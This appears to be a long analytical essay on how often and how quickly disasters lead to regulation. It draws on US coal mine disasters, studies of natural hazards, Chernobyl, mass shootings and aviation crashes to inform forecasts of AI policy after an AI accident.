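American coal miners say that "safety laws are written with the blood of miners." *Why Miners Are Cynical About the Prospects for Reform*, published by History News Network in June 2006, supports the saying with examples. Congress created the Bureau of Mines after an explosion at Monongah in 1907, passed a strict safety law after one at Farmington in 1968, and replaced that law after two explosions at the Scotia mine in 1976. Because an explosion at the Sago mine had killed 12 men that January, the article predicted another law within weeks, and Congress did pass one.

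A forecaster needs to know what share of disasters were followed by a law, but the list shows only what share of laws followed a disaster. Suppose a historian matches each of the six main federal coal safety laws since 1900 with one earlier disaster. Then 100% of the laws followed a disaster. But American coal mines had about 505 disasters between 1901 and 2010, so the six matched with a law are only about 1% of the total.

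### Four disasters that laws followed

The explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, on 6 December 1907 killed 362 men and boys, more than any other American mine disaster. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker's *Underground Coal Mine Disasters 1900* reports that four other explosions brought that month's total to 703 deaths. In May 1910 Congress responded by creating the Bureau of Mines. The bureau could do research and investigate accidents, but its staff had no right to enter and inspect mines until 1941.

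Farmington is less than five miles from Monongah. When its mine exploded on 20 November 1968, 99 men were underground and 78 of them died. People watched coverage of the disaster on television at home. Ken Hechler, then a West Virginia congressman, recalls in e-WV's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation* that he paid for widows and hundreds of miners to come to Washington, and that 40,000 miners went on strike for a better law in defiance of their union's leaders. President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on 30 December 1969. It required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine, fines for every violation and limits on coal dust.

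Methane exploded at the Scotia mine in Kentucky on 9 March 1976 and killed 15 men. Two days later, a second explosion killed 11 more, including several inspectors, during the recovery work. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of November 1977 put coal and other mines under one law and moved enforcement from the Department of the Interior to the Department of Labor.

The Sago explosion, in West Virginia on 2 January 2006, killed one miner at once. Twelve others put up a barricade and waited, each with breathing equipment designed to last an hour. Rescuers took 41 hours to reach them, and by then 11 had died of carbon monoxide poisoning. CDC's *Underground Coal Mining Disasters and Fatalities* reports that the men were 700 feet from fresh air and could have walked out, but nobody on the surface could tell them. The MINER Act, which became law that June, required mines to store at least two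 more hours of oxygen per miner and to install wireless communications by July 2009. These requirements closely match what went wrong at Sago, which is better evidence of the disaster's influence than the dates alone.

### A count of every disaster

The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) defines a mine disaster as an accident that kills five or more people. It has counted these accidents whether or not a law followed, which makes coal mining a useful test. The table shows how many were followed within two years by one of the six main laws.

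| Period | Coal mine disasters | Main federal laws | Share of disasters followed by a law within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1925 | 305 | 1910 | about 11% |
| 1926–1950 | 147 | 1941 | about 10% |
| 1951–1975 | 35 | 1952, 1969 | about 17% |
| 1976–2010 | 18 | 1977, 2006 | 22% |
| Whole period | 505 | six laws | about 12% |

Only the 22% figure is calculated from the exact date of every disaster. The first row is estimated from yearly totals of 12 disasters in 1908, 20 in 1909 and 19 in 1910. The two middle rows are based on the assumption that disasters were spread evenly over the years before 1970, so they could be off by several percentage points.

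Monongah, the most famous case, doesn't count as a success here because the Bureau of Mines was created two years and five months after the explosion. A three-year limit would include it and raise the share for 1901–1925 to about one in six.

Even 12% overstates how often disasters led to laws. In the first quarter of the twentieth century there was a coal mine disaster about once a month, so every law Congress passed came soon after one. Congress created the Federal Reserve in December 1913, two months after an explosion killed 263 miners at Stag Canon in New Mexico, and nobody thinks the two are connected. All 20 disasters in 1909 count as followed by the 1910 law, though most were probably too small to have had much to do with it.

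The result also depends on which laws qualify. The 1910 law created a research agency, and the 1941 law let inspectors into mines but gave them no safety standards to apply. The 1952 Act was the first of the six with mandatory standards and some power to enforce them. Under a strict measure of reliability, only the laws from 1952 onwards count, and the overall figure falls to under 3%. A more generous count could add to the six two lesser laws that appear in MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*. One, from 1947, set unenforceable standards that expired after a year. The other, from 1966, extended the 1952 Act to small mines. Including both raises the figure to about 15%.

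A count of federal statutes misses some responses. States also passed mining laws, starting with Pennsylvania in 1870, and regulators can act without Congress. After a fire killed 91 men at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho in 1972, federal officials had new rules on emergency training and evacuation drills in place by April 1973. The share of disasters followed by some binding rule is therefore higher than the share followed by a federal law, but nobody seems to have counted how much higher.

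### Death tolls and the disasters that no law followed

For the 21 coal mine disasters since 1970, MSHA gives every date and death toll, so no estimation is necessary.

| Deaths | Disasters | Followed by a law within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 4 | 1 (Scotia) |
| 10 to 19 | 5 | 1 (Sago) |
| 5 to 9 | 12 | 2 (Porter Tunnel and Darby) |
| Total | 21 | 4 (19%) |

The share rises slightly with the number of deaths, from 17% to 25%, but adding or removing one case in any row could reverse the order. Porter Tunnel, a flood that killed nine men in Pennsylvania in March 1977, qualifies mainly because it happened between the Scotia explosions and the law that followed them. Darby, an explosion that killed five in Kentucky, happened less than a month before the 2006 law.

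Very high death tolls don't seem to have guaranteed a law in the earlier record either. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker name 15 disasters since 1900 that killed at least 100 people. Three of the 15 (20%) were followed within two years by one of the six main laws. Their list covers only disasters they considered major, so this figure is rough.

Some disasters that were not followed by a law were worse than the famous ones. On 30 December 1970, exactly a year after Nixon signed the new safety law, an explosion at the Finley mines in Kentucky killed 38 men. Members of Congress could reasonably have thought they had just dealt with the problem. But this explanation applies to only three of the 21 disasters, and excluding them raises the share followed by a law from 19% to 22%.

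Five disasters between November 1980 and January 1982, two of them on consecutive days, killed 48 miners. According to Kingdon, several accidents close together should be harder to dismiss than one, yet no federal law followed. In 2006, three accidents that killed 19 people led to a law in under six months. The Reagan administration's dislike of regulation may not explain the difference, because George W. Bush signed the 2006 law, and the History News Network article describes his mine safety officials as hostile to regulation too.

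The closest comparison with Sago, where 12 men died, is an accident that killed 13 at a Jim Walter Resources mine in Alabama on 23 September 2001. Most of them were on their way to rescue an injured colleague when a second explosion hit them. The attacks on New York and Washington had happened twelve days earlier, so the press and Congress probably had little attention to spare for a mine accident.

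On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men, more than at Scotia or Sago and the most in an American coal mine disaster since 1970. The year before, coal mining deaths had fallen to 18, then the lowest figure MSHA had recorded. Congress passed no new mine safety law after the explosion, and the 1977 Act, as amended in 2006, is still in force. Someone who knew only about Farmington, Scotia and Sago would have been confident that another law was coming.

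### Other biases in the record

If Congress had passed a law after the Upper Big Branch explosion, scholars would now cite it as a focusing event alongside Farmington. Applying the label only after a law passes makes disasters seem more likely to produce laws than they are, and so does setting no limit on the time between the disaster and the law. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker include the Stag Canon explosion of 1913 among the disasters that led to the law of 1941. If a gap of 28 years is allowed, almost any disaster will eventually be counted as having led to a law.

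Historians may also credit a disaster with a law that was already on its way. MSHA's *Mining Disasters* records that the Johnson administration sent Congress a much stronger mine safety bill in the autumn of 1968, before Farmington, but too late for Congress to act on it that year. The Nixon administration then expanded Johnson's proposals, and Congress might well have passed some version of them without the explosion. Crediting the disaster in such cases doesn't affect reliability, which counts a rule whether or not the disaster caused it, but it does exaggerate the disaster's effect. Officials also disagree about which disaster led to which law. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker attribute the 1977 law to Scotia, while MSHA's *Mine Disaster*, a page marking the anniversary of Farmington, treats that explosion as the catalyst for both the 1969 and the 1977 laws.

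Disasters that somebody prevented bias the record in the opposite direction. Later in the month of the Sago explosion, a fire trapped 72 men in a Canadian potash mine. They went to a sealed room stocked with oxygen, food and water, and all of them came out unharmed 26 hours later. No list of mine disasters includes this fire, because nobody died. When governments or companies take precautions early, potential disasters never enter the data, so the remaining cases come disproportionately from places that acted late. A forecaster who studies only disasters will underestimate how often governments control a danger in advance. The forecaster may also underestimate how governments respond to disasters, since the hazards left in the sample are often those whose industries fought hardest against rules.

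Much of the evidence on focusing events is American, and it's hard to tell whether this makes the estimate of how often governments respond too high or too low. A federal bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and can be vetoed by the president, so a parliamentary government with a secure majority might respond more often. But after thalidomide, the United States acted years before Britain or West Germany. China is a large omission for mining, because more than 5,000 miners a year were dying there in the mid-2000s.

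The most important gap for AI forecasts is that the record includes no catastrophes that left nobody able to respond. A government survived every disaster on record, so the record can't be used to estimate how often a technology's first serious accident might be that severe. Applying a historical response rate to AI without adjusting for this makes the estimate too optimistic. For example, if governments respond to 20% of survivable disasters, and the first major AI disaster has a 70% chance of being survivable, the chance of a response to it is 14%.

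### Judging regulation by its failures

Disasters can also give a misleading picture of the rules in force when they happened. Coglianese and Carrigan (2012), in *Oversight in Hindsight*, examined this problem after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the American housing finance crisis. They argue that critics and lawmakers usually blame regulation first after a national disaster, but that changing it is not always necessary or wise. Oxholm (2013), in *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, summarizes their chapter as a case for careful deliberation before any sweeping change.

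A single accident is poor evidence of whether safety rules work. Suppose the rules cut the chance of a major accident from 10% a year to 2%. Over fifty years the country should expect one accident instead of five. When that one happens, investigators will look for a rule that failed and will probably find one, but nobody will investigate the four accidents that the rules prevented. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observes that reviews after a crisis very often conclude that policy took too little account of extreme events. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, a bipartisan inquiry found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for "standard" hurricanes.

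The death rate among American coal miners fell by more than 90% between 1955 and 2025. MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists 420 deaths among about 260,000 miners in 1955 and eight among about 62,000 in 2025. A list of disasters leaves out this decline, so Sago and Upper Big Branch, taken alone, suggest that regulation was failing. Better technology and changes in mining methods account for part of the decline, but two terrible accidents don't show that the laws achieved nothing.

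This matters for forecasts in which an AI accident leads to a new law. Such a law would count towards reliability even if legislators had misunderstood the accident or the old rules had been adequate.

### Comparing disasters with ordinary times

The best protection against selection bias is to decide which events belong in the study before finding out what followed them. This is harder than it sounds. A fire at the Alma mine in West Virginia killed two men in January 2006 and helped bring about that year's law, but it falls below MSHA's threshold of five deaths. e-WV's *Coal Mine Deaths* sets the threshold at three. Researchers can defend either number if they choose it in advance. Lowering it afterwards to include Alma, without adding every other accident that killed two people, would inflate the success rate.

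Once the list is fixed, every case that led to nothing has to stay in it. For coal mining since 1970, that means 17 of the 21 disasters.

A success rate also needs a baseline, because legislatures pass laws even when no disaster has just happened. Between the start of 1970 and the end of 2010, Congress passed two of the six main coal laws. The two-year periods before them cover four of those 41 years, so a date picked at random had about a 10% chance of being followed by a law within two years. The chance for a date with a disaster was 19%. Taken at face value, a disaster roughly doubled the chance of a law, but a law was still unlikely.

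The dates of only two laws are weak evidence that mine disasters cause legislation. Disasters were frequent enough between 1976 and 2010 that a law passed at a random moment had about a 62% chance of following one within two years. Two such laws would both have done so nearly 40% of the time by chance. Most of the case for Sago's influence therefore rests on what Congress put in the 2006 Act. To measure the effect of disasters with more confidence, researchers need data on many more legislatures, some with a recent disaster and some without.

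## Statistical studies of policy after disasters and shootings

Researchers have measured how much disasters change policy by comparing many governments over the same years, some of which happened to have more disasters than others. The effect can be zero even in a country that passes a rule after every disaster, if it would have passed those rules anyway.

### Floods, storms and earthquakes

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters lead to better policy, using grades that 85 countries gave themselves under the Hyogo Framework for Action. Governments adopted this United Nations programme in 2005 to reduce the damage from natural hazards. About every two years, participating countries graded their progress on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning, education and emergency preparedness, from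 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers calculated how much each country's average grade changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They then checked whether countries improved more if their disasters from 2007 to 2011 had been unusually frequent or severe. They judged what was usual for each country from records of 10,976 natural hazard events since 1970.

Countries with worse disasters did not improve more, whether the researchers counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The correlations were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Controlling for national income, hazard type and each country's starting grade did not change the result.

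About three quarters of the countries gave themselves higher grades in the second period, so this is not evidence that governments do nothing after disasters. A forecaster who predicted progress after a bad run of disasters would usually have been right, but would have been right just as often about countries with few recent disasters.

The grades are also a crude measure of policy. Governments grade themselves, and the officials who fill in the forms often work for the agency whose progress they are judging. Japan's economic losses in the study period were more than three times its long-run average, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Its grade did not change, even though it shut down all its nuclear reactors after that disaster. Chile also had unusually heavy losses, and its grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest improvement in the sample. Every country in the sample had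 at least one disaster between 2007 and 2011, so the study compares bad years with ordinary ones and can't show how a disaster affects policy in a country that is not used to them.

Wanner (2020), in *Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance under the Hyogo Framework*, analysed the same grades with a different statistical model and got a more mixed result. Countries were more likely to improve after unusually large financial losses. The same was true when disasters had affected a large share of the population, especially if citizens could vote and speak freely. Unusually high death tolls went with less improvement, perhaps because very deadly disasters overwhelm a government. But Wanner's main model had more than a dozen explanatory factors and only 112 observations, so some of these findings could easily be due to chance. Some of the improvements may also have come before the disaster,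 because each reporting period lasts about two years. Two reasonable analyses of the same grades disagree, so the grades probably can't show whether disasters have a modest effect.

A 2022 study matched 3,604 measures that 549 cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as flood defences and evacuation plans, with the disasters that had struck their regions in the previous five years. Deaths made little difference to the number of measures. Economic losses led cities to report more measures against the type of disaster they had just had, but only in countries with stable politics and civil services that appoint people on merit. Nearly all the cities in the most stable countries were in rich countries, so wealth may explain this result instead. Cities with more frequent disasters reported fewer measures against other kinds of hazard, so a city that keeps flooding may prepare for floods and neglect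 heatwaves. If governments treat AI the same way, a cyberattack might lead them to make rules on cyberattacks but neglect AI's other dangers.

### Chernobyl and the building of reactors

Nuclear accidents are a closer comparison for AI than earthquakes, because people can decide to stop building reactors. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, tested whether the accidents at Lucens in Switzerland (1969), Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) affected how much reactor capacity 31 countries began to build each year from 1965 to 2009. The model controlled for each country's energy consumption and for how much capacity it had started building the year before.

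Only Chernobyl reduced reactor construction starts worldwide. Three Mile Island had no clear effect outside the United States, where the estimated effect was large and lasted until the data ended. A journal version, *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (2014), reached the same main conclusions. In the working paper, Chernobyl's effect wore off in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005, and it had no negative effect in Japan. In Belgium, Canada, Germany and several other countries, the effect had not worn off by 2009.

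The estimates of how long each effect lasted are the weakest part of the analysis. Csereklyei ran 30,504 regressions for each country, one for every possible combination of durations, and kept the best fit. Choosing durations this way and then testing them on the same data makes an effect look more certain than it is. It also produced some implausible results, such as the finding that a Swiss accident held back Chinese reactors until 2004, and Csereklyei calls several of them highly questionable. For Three Mile Island in the United States, the best-fitting duration ran to the last year of the data. The estimate therefore does little more than compare the years before 1979 with the years after, and American nuclear power was already in trouble before 1979.

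The size of Chernobyl's effect is uncertain too. Csereklyei estimates that annual new capacity would have been 82% higher without the accident, but the estimate shrinks by about a third once the model allows for a general downward trend. In at least half of the country-years nobody started a reactor, which makes any percentage hard to interpret. The finding on Three Mile Island also depends on the method. A 2012 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei summarises, looked at whether countries built reactors at all and found that both accidents mattered.

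*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) studies the political response to Chernobyl. Across 34 countries, annual growth in the number of working reactors fell after 1986, and it fell most in democracies. Depending on the statistical model, the average democracy added between 0.7 and 1.2 fewer reactors a year than before, while the drop in other countries was at most 0.3.

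These are before-and-after comparisons. Chernobyl affected every country at the same time, so there is no unaffected country to compare with, and the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1986, such as the collapse in oil prices that year. Reactors also take many years to build, and construction starts had been falling worldwide since 1977, so some of the slowdown in the late 1980s was already certain when Chernobyl exploded. An earlier account of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer construction delays, which could have started immediately after the accident.

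Makarin and colleagues matched votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress with campaign donations from fossil fuel companies, which compete with nuclear power. Members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often after the Chernobyl accident, particularly on close votes, but not before it. The donations also increased after the accident, and American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles.

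In Britain, Members of Parliament officially sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident. They didn't speak more about other threats to public safety, so a general concern for safety probably doesn't explain the change. The American donations are harder to interpret, because companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds. Still, the findings from both countries fit Sabatier's account, in which an accident helps a camp that already exists and has clear aims.

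The slowdown may not have made nuclear power safer. According to Makarin and colleagues, democracies that stopped building new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors have more accidents. These countries also burned more fossil fuel. The researchers estimate that the resulting air pollution shortened lives by a total of 318 million years worldwide, though they warn against taking the figure literally. Chernobyl is the clearest case in these studies of an accident that changed what governments and companies did on a large scale, and the change may have increased the total harm.

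### Mass shootings and American gun laws

In a natural experiment, something close to chance determines who is exposed to an event, much as a researcher would randomly assign treatments in a trial. Mass shootings in the United States come close to a natural experiment because the fifty state legislatures make most American gun law and nobody can predict which state will have the next shooting.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) used a method called difference-in-differences in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*. Suppose legislators in one state introduce 16 gun bills in the year before a shooting and 21 in the year after. Some of that increase of five might have happened anyway, so researchers subtract the change over the same period in states without a shooting. If the number of bills in those states rose by three, they attribute the remaining two to the shooting. The method assumes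 that without the shooting, the number of bills in the first state would have changed by the same amount as in the others.

This assumption is reasonable here. Luca and colleagues checked 32 characteristics of states, and only unemployment was significantly associated with the chance of a mass shooting. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and, as expected, found no effect.

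The researchers counted a shooting if it killed at least four people, at least three of whom were not relatives or partners of the killer, and had no link to gangs or other crime. There were 169 such shootings between 1989 and 2014. They also collected every state firearms bill from 1990 onwards, 20,409 in all, of which 3,199 became law.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings cause only about 0.13% of American gun deaths, so this is a large response. One death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as roughly 125 ordinary gun homicides, although this estimate is very imprecise.

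The effect on laws was much weaker. The number of gun laws of all kinds rose by an estimated 9%, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. An average state passed about 2.6 gun laws a year, so a 9% rise would mean one extra law for every four or five shootings. The effect also differed between the parties.

| In the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
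|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not significant) |
| Gun laws passed | 32% more | 7% more (not significant) |
| Laws loosening restrictions | 115% more | fewer (not significant) |
| Laws tightening restrictions | no significant change | no significant change |

After shootings, Republican legislatures passed more than twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions as they otherwise would have. Supporters see these laws as a sensible response. After a gunman attacked Santa Fe High School, for example, Texas expanded a programme that trains school staff to carry weapons, and one Republican legislator argued that it takes armed people to stop armed attackers.

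The finding that shootings don't lead to stricter laws is less certain than it looks. Luca and colleagues had two people classify each law from a summary, and the two often disagreed. Only 37% of the laws could be used to study whether gun rules became stricter or looser, so the researchers could have missed a moderate increase in strict laws. They did find a significant increase, under both parties, after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result is based on only 11 cases.

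The method also misses any effect a shooting has on the whole country. If a massacre in Connecticut prompted every state to pass one more gun law, Connecticut's increase would be the same as every other state's, and the estimated effect would be zero. The worst shootings get the most national coverage, so the method probably understates their influence the most.

Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, tested whether mass shootings change individual legislators' positions on gun policy. They used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive. They then compared legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with those who did not. The comparison covered 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators.

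On average, the affected legislators did not change their positions. This null result is more informative than the one on strict laws because the estimate is precise enough to rule out a shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between legislators. Some individuals were exceptions, including the two Republicans who represented the area around Sandy Hook Elementary School in the Connecticut legislature, who both supported a strict new gun law after the 2012 massacre there.

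Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators who had mass shootings in their districts. One Republican recalled the party warning that every tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm the story, but it illustrates how a party can keep its members from breaking with its position even after shootings in their districts.

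These results fit those of Luca and colleagues if shootings change what legislatures vote on rather than how members vote. The majority party largely controls which bills reach a vote. A Republican majority that already wants looser gun laws can pass them when guns are in the news, without persuading anyone. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, since the proposals and the votes existed before the shooting.

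### What happens when a disaster misses the news

Media attention is the obvious link between an event and a political response, but its effect is hard to measure. Worse disasters get more coverage and also need more help, so coverage and aid would rise together even if coverage had no influence on officials. Luca and colleagues found that each hour of evening news about guns after a shooting was associated with 13% more gun bills, but they could not fully separate the effect of the coverage from that of the death toll.

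In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They recorded whether American television news covered each one and whether the US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief. About 10% of the disasters got coverage and 19% got relief.

They then looked at disasters that coincided with other major news. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the United States sent no relief. A similar storm had struck India a year earlier, when there was less news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

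The Olympic Games are a cleaner test than a comparison of two storms, because they fill the news but can't make a flood in another country worse. Disasters during the Games were about 5 percentage points less likely to get coverage and 6 points less likely to get relief, a drop of nearly a third from the usual relief rate. Busy news periods in general had a similar effect.

Eisensee and Strömberg think it unlikely that the Games affect officials by distracting them directly rather than through news coverage, partly because the effect remained when they left out the most politically charged Olympics. They also found the effect when they excluded the busiest third of news periods and compared only moderate and quiet ones. A quiet news week seems unlikely to make an official more generous unless coverage matters.

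For most disasters, coverage makes little difference to whether relief is given, because the need is either overwhelming or slight. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points on average. For disasters that get coverage only when there is little other news, they estimate an increase of about 70 points, though with a wide margin of error. Television coverage also depends heavily on the type of disaster. A drought would have to kill about 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

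The 2001 mine accident in Alabama fits this pattern, although a single case can't show why Congress passed no law. The response to an AI accident may likewise depend partly on what else happens that week, which nobody can forecast. An accident with dramatic pictures is also likely to get more of a response than a slower failure that does more damage.

### Why attention rises more than lawmaking

The differences between these results may partly reflect how many people must agree before a government acts. An American ambassador can declare a foreign disaster without asking Congress, and a single state legislator can introduce a bill. Both respond strongly to events in the news. Passing a law takes a majority of legislators and usually a governor's signature, and shootings have only a weak effect on this step on average. Relief and gun laws are too different to compare directly, but the comparison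 of bills with laws uses the same states and the same shootings.

The party in power matters more for the direction of new laws than for their number. In Republican states, shootings are followed by a burst of new laws that loosen gun control, though an average across all the states would suggest almost no effect. Democratic legislatures did not pass significantly more laws tightening gun control, even though most of their members presumably wanted to. One possible reason is that supporters of gun control were less organised. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that groups in favour of gun control had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership, and that opponents were more likely to write letters and donate money.

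Chernobyl seems to have had a large and widespread effect on reactor construction, which makes it look like an exception, but halting construction is easier than passing a law. A new reactor needs licences, finance and often years of local consent, so opponents can stop it at many points, and a government can let a project lapse without a vote. The binding treaties that followed the accident within five months were modest by comparison.

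This difference could matter a great deal for AI. If companies need a government's permission to train or release a powerful system, officials can respond to an accident by withholding permission. If companies can proceed unless a law forbids it, opponents of AI would have to win a majority in a legislature, and the gun studies show how hard that can be.

### How far these results apply to AI

Governments would probably react more strongly to an AI accident than to a natural disaster. A country that floods every few years already has rules about floods, and officials learn little from one more. Nobody makes floods, so there is no manufacturer to regulate. A first serious AI accident would be new to everyone, and a particular company would have built the system. But that company would have lawyers and lobbyists to resist regulation, and a great deal to lose from it. No industry depends on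 floods continuing, though property developers may resist stricter building codes after one.

Gun policy is a good guide to AI policy only if AI becomes as partisan as guns are. American politicians had taken sides on guns long before most of the shootings in these studies, and their parties punished them for changing their minds. If an AI accident happens before the parties have settled positions, legislators will have more freedom to respond to what went wrong. After that, an accident might simply give each party another argument for the position it already holds.

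Of the three, nuclear power is the technology most similar to AI, but there is the least evidence about it. Csereklyei tested only three accidents, and just one had a clear effect worldwide. The work on fossil fuel companies also suggests asking which established industries would gain if governments restricted AI, which forecasts seldom do. Fossil fuel companies were rich competitors of nuclear power and were ready to exploit its worst accident. AI might have fewer such opponents, since many of the largest companies in other industries are its customers.

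All of these estimates except those on nuclear accidents also describe fairly ordinary events. A natural disaster enters the database if it kills ten people or affects a hundred, and a mass shooting enters Luca and colleagues' data if it kills four. People who expect an AI accident to change policy usually have something much worse in mind. The stricter gun laws that followed the deadliest shootings are some evidence that more severe events are more likely to change policy, but the Hyogo grades and the American coal mine record give this idea little support. None of the data include an event on the scale that some AI forecasters imagine.

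Forecasters therefore can't copy a number from these studies, but can use them to check how much a forecast depends on the assumed effect of an accident. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of passing a binding AI rule in the next two years if nothing dramatic happens. If an AI accident had the same proportional effect as a mass shooting has on the number of state gun laws, the chance would rise to about 22%. If an accident doubled the chance, as the coal record suggests at face value, it would be 40%. Many people who count on an accident to bring about regulation seem to expect a chance nearer 90%, but none of the statistical studies supports an effect that large.

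They could still be right about the longer run. Luca and colleagues measured only the year after each shooting. A study of the Exxon Valdez spill with the same limit would have missed the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress took almost 17 months to pass.

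## How long legislation takes after a disaster

Congress took 17 months to legislate after the Exxon Valdez spill, which is close to the American norm. For ten federal laws that followed well-known disasters involving drugs, mines, oil tankers and aircraft, the median time from the event to the president's signature was just over 17 months. This median is not a reliable forecast of how soon an AI accident would lead to a law in effect, because it excludes every disaster that no law followed and because a newly signed law often has no effect for years.

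Governments respond to a disaster on three timescales. Officials can use emergency powers they already hold within days or weeks. Passing a new law (the enactment lag) usually takes months or years, and putting it into effect (the implementation lag) often takes several years more. American aviation is a good case for measuring all three because crashes have exact dates and one agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has regulated civil flying since 1958.

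### Emergency action

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Two days later, the FAA (2025) began restricting helicopter flights along that part of the Potomac River. In March it permanently closed the helicopter route involved. A formal regulation, the FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026), took effect on 23 January 2026, the day the agency published it. The FAA skipped the usual public comment beforehand, arguing that a delay could lead to a similar accident.

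The measured speed of an emergency response can depend on which event it is counted from. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. The FAA told airlines to give pilots new instructions but let the plane keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. China and the European Union had already grounded it.

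In both cases, the FAA could act quickly because it did not need a vote. American regulators also approved new trading pauses within five weeks of the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices.

Emergency orders tend to be narrow, though. The helicopter restrictions covered a few miles of river. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, wanted aircraft in busy airspace everywhere to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. It had recommended this since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), but the FAA had never required it. And only Congress could repeal a provision in a defence law that exempted military aircraft from broadcasting their positions.

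### From the crash to the signature

Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people on board. President Eisenhower had appointed a retired general, Edward Curtis, in February 1956 to plan for the arrival of passenger jets. In April 1957 Curtis proposed a temporary board to develop a better air traffic control system. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* reports that the Cabinet approved the idea in two days and that Congress passed Curtis's draft bill almost word for word. Eisenhower signed it on 14 August.

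Curtis also recommended a permanent, independent aviation agency, and the administration planned to send Congress a bill in January 1959 to create one. On 21 April 1958 an airliner and an Air Force fighter collided over Las Vegas, killing 49 people. Another airliner hit a military training jet over Maryland on 20 May, killing 12. The chairmen of the relevant committees introduced bills the next day, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August. The Act became law almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision but only three months after the one over Maryland. The 1958 crashes probably brought the planned law forward by perhaps a year.

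Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009 and killed 50 people. In June the FAA announced a "Call to Action" on airline safety and pilot training, which relied heavily on voluntary programmes. President Obama signed a law on pilot training and qualifications on 1 August 2010, almost 18 months after the crash.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law that tightened the approval of new aircraft designs. President Trump signed it on 27 December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. The FAA had already lifted its emergency grounding of the plane on 18 November.

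Congress has still not finished its response to the Washington collision. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. House leaders brought the bill up on 24 February 2026 under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. Members voted 264 to 133 in favour, and the bill would have passed if one more had switched sides. The Pentagon had raised objections shortly before the vote (Washington Examiner, *House fails to pass ROTOR Act after Pentagon raises late objections*, 2026). In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10.

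On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the two transport committees announced an agreement in principle on civilian aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that they were still negotiating over military aircraft. Nearly 22 months after the collision, Congress had not enacted a law, although almost all its members had voted for some version of one.

### After the signature

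The agency created by the Federal Aviation Act opened on 31 December 1958, four months after Eisenhower signed the act. The Colgan law took much longer to implement. *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act, but Challenges Remain* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) lists eight deadlines on pilot training, qualifications and mentoring that the FAA had missed. The FAA had finished five of the tasks late and had not yet finished the other three. The auditors cited industry opposition and the complexity of rulemaking. The FAA had proposed one of the unfinished rules, on crew training, in January 2009, a month before the crash.

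The rule on pilot qualifications was a year late, but Congress had written into the Act that every airline pilot would need an airline transport pilot certificate by August 2013, even if the FAA had not finished the rule. The certificate normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. The FAA's rule would let military pilots and graduates in aviation qualify with fewer hours, so airlines that disliked the requirement had a reason to want the rule finished. The FAA published the rule on 15 July 2013 and required compliance by 1 August, almost four and a half years after the crash.

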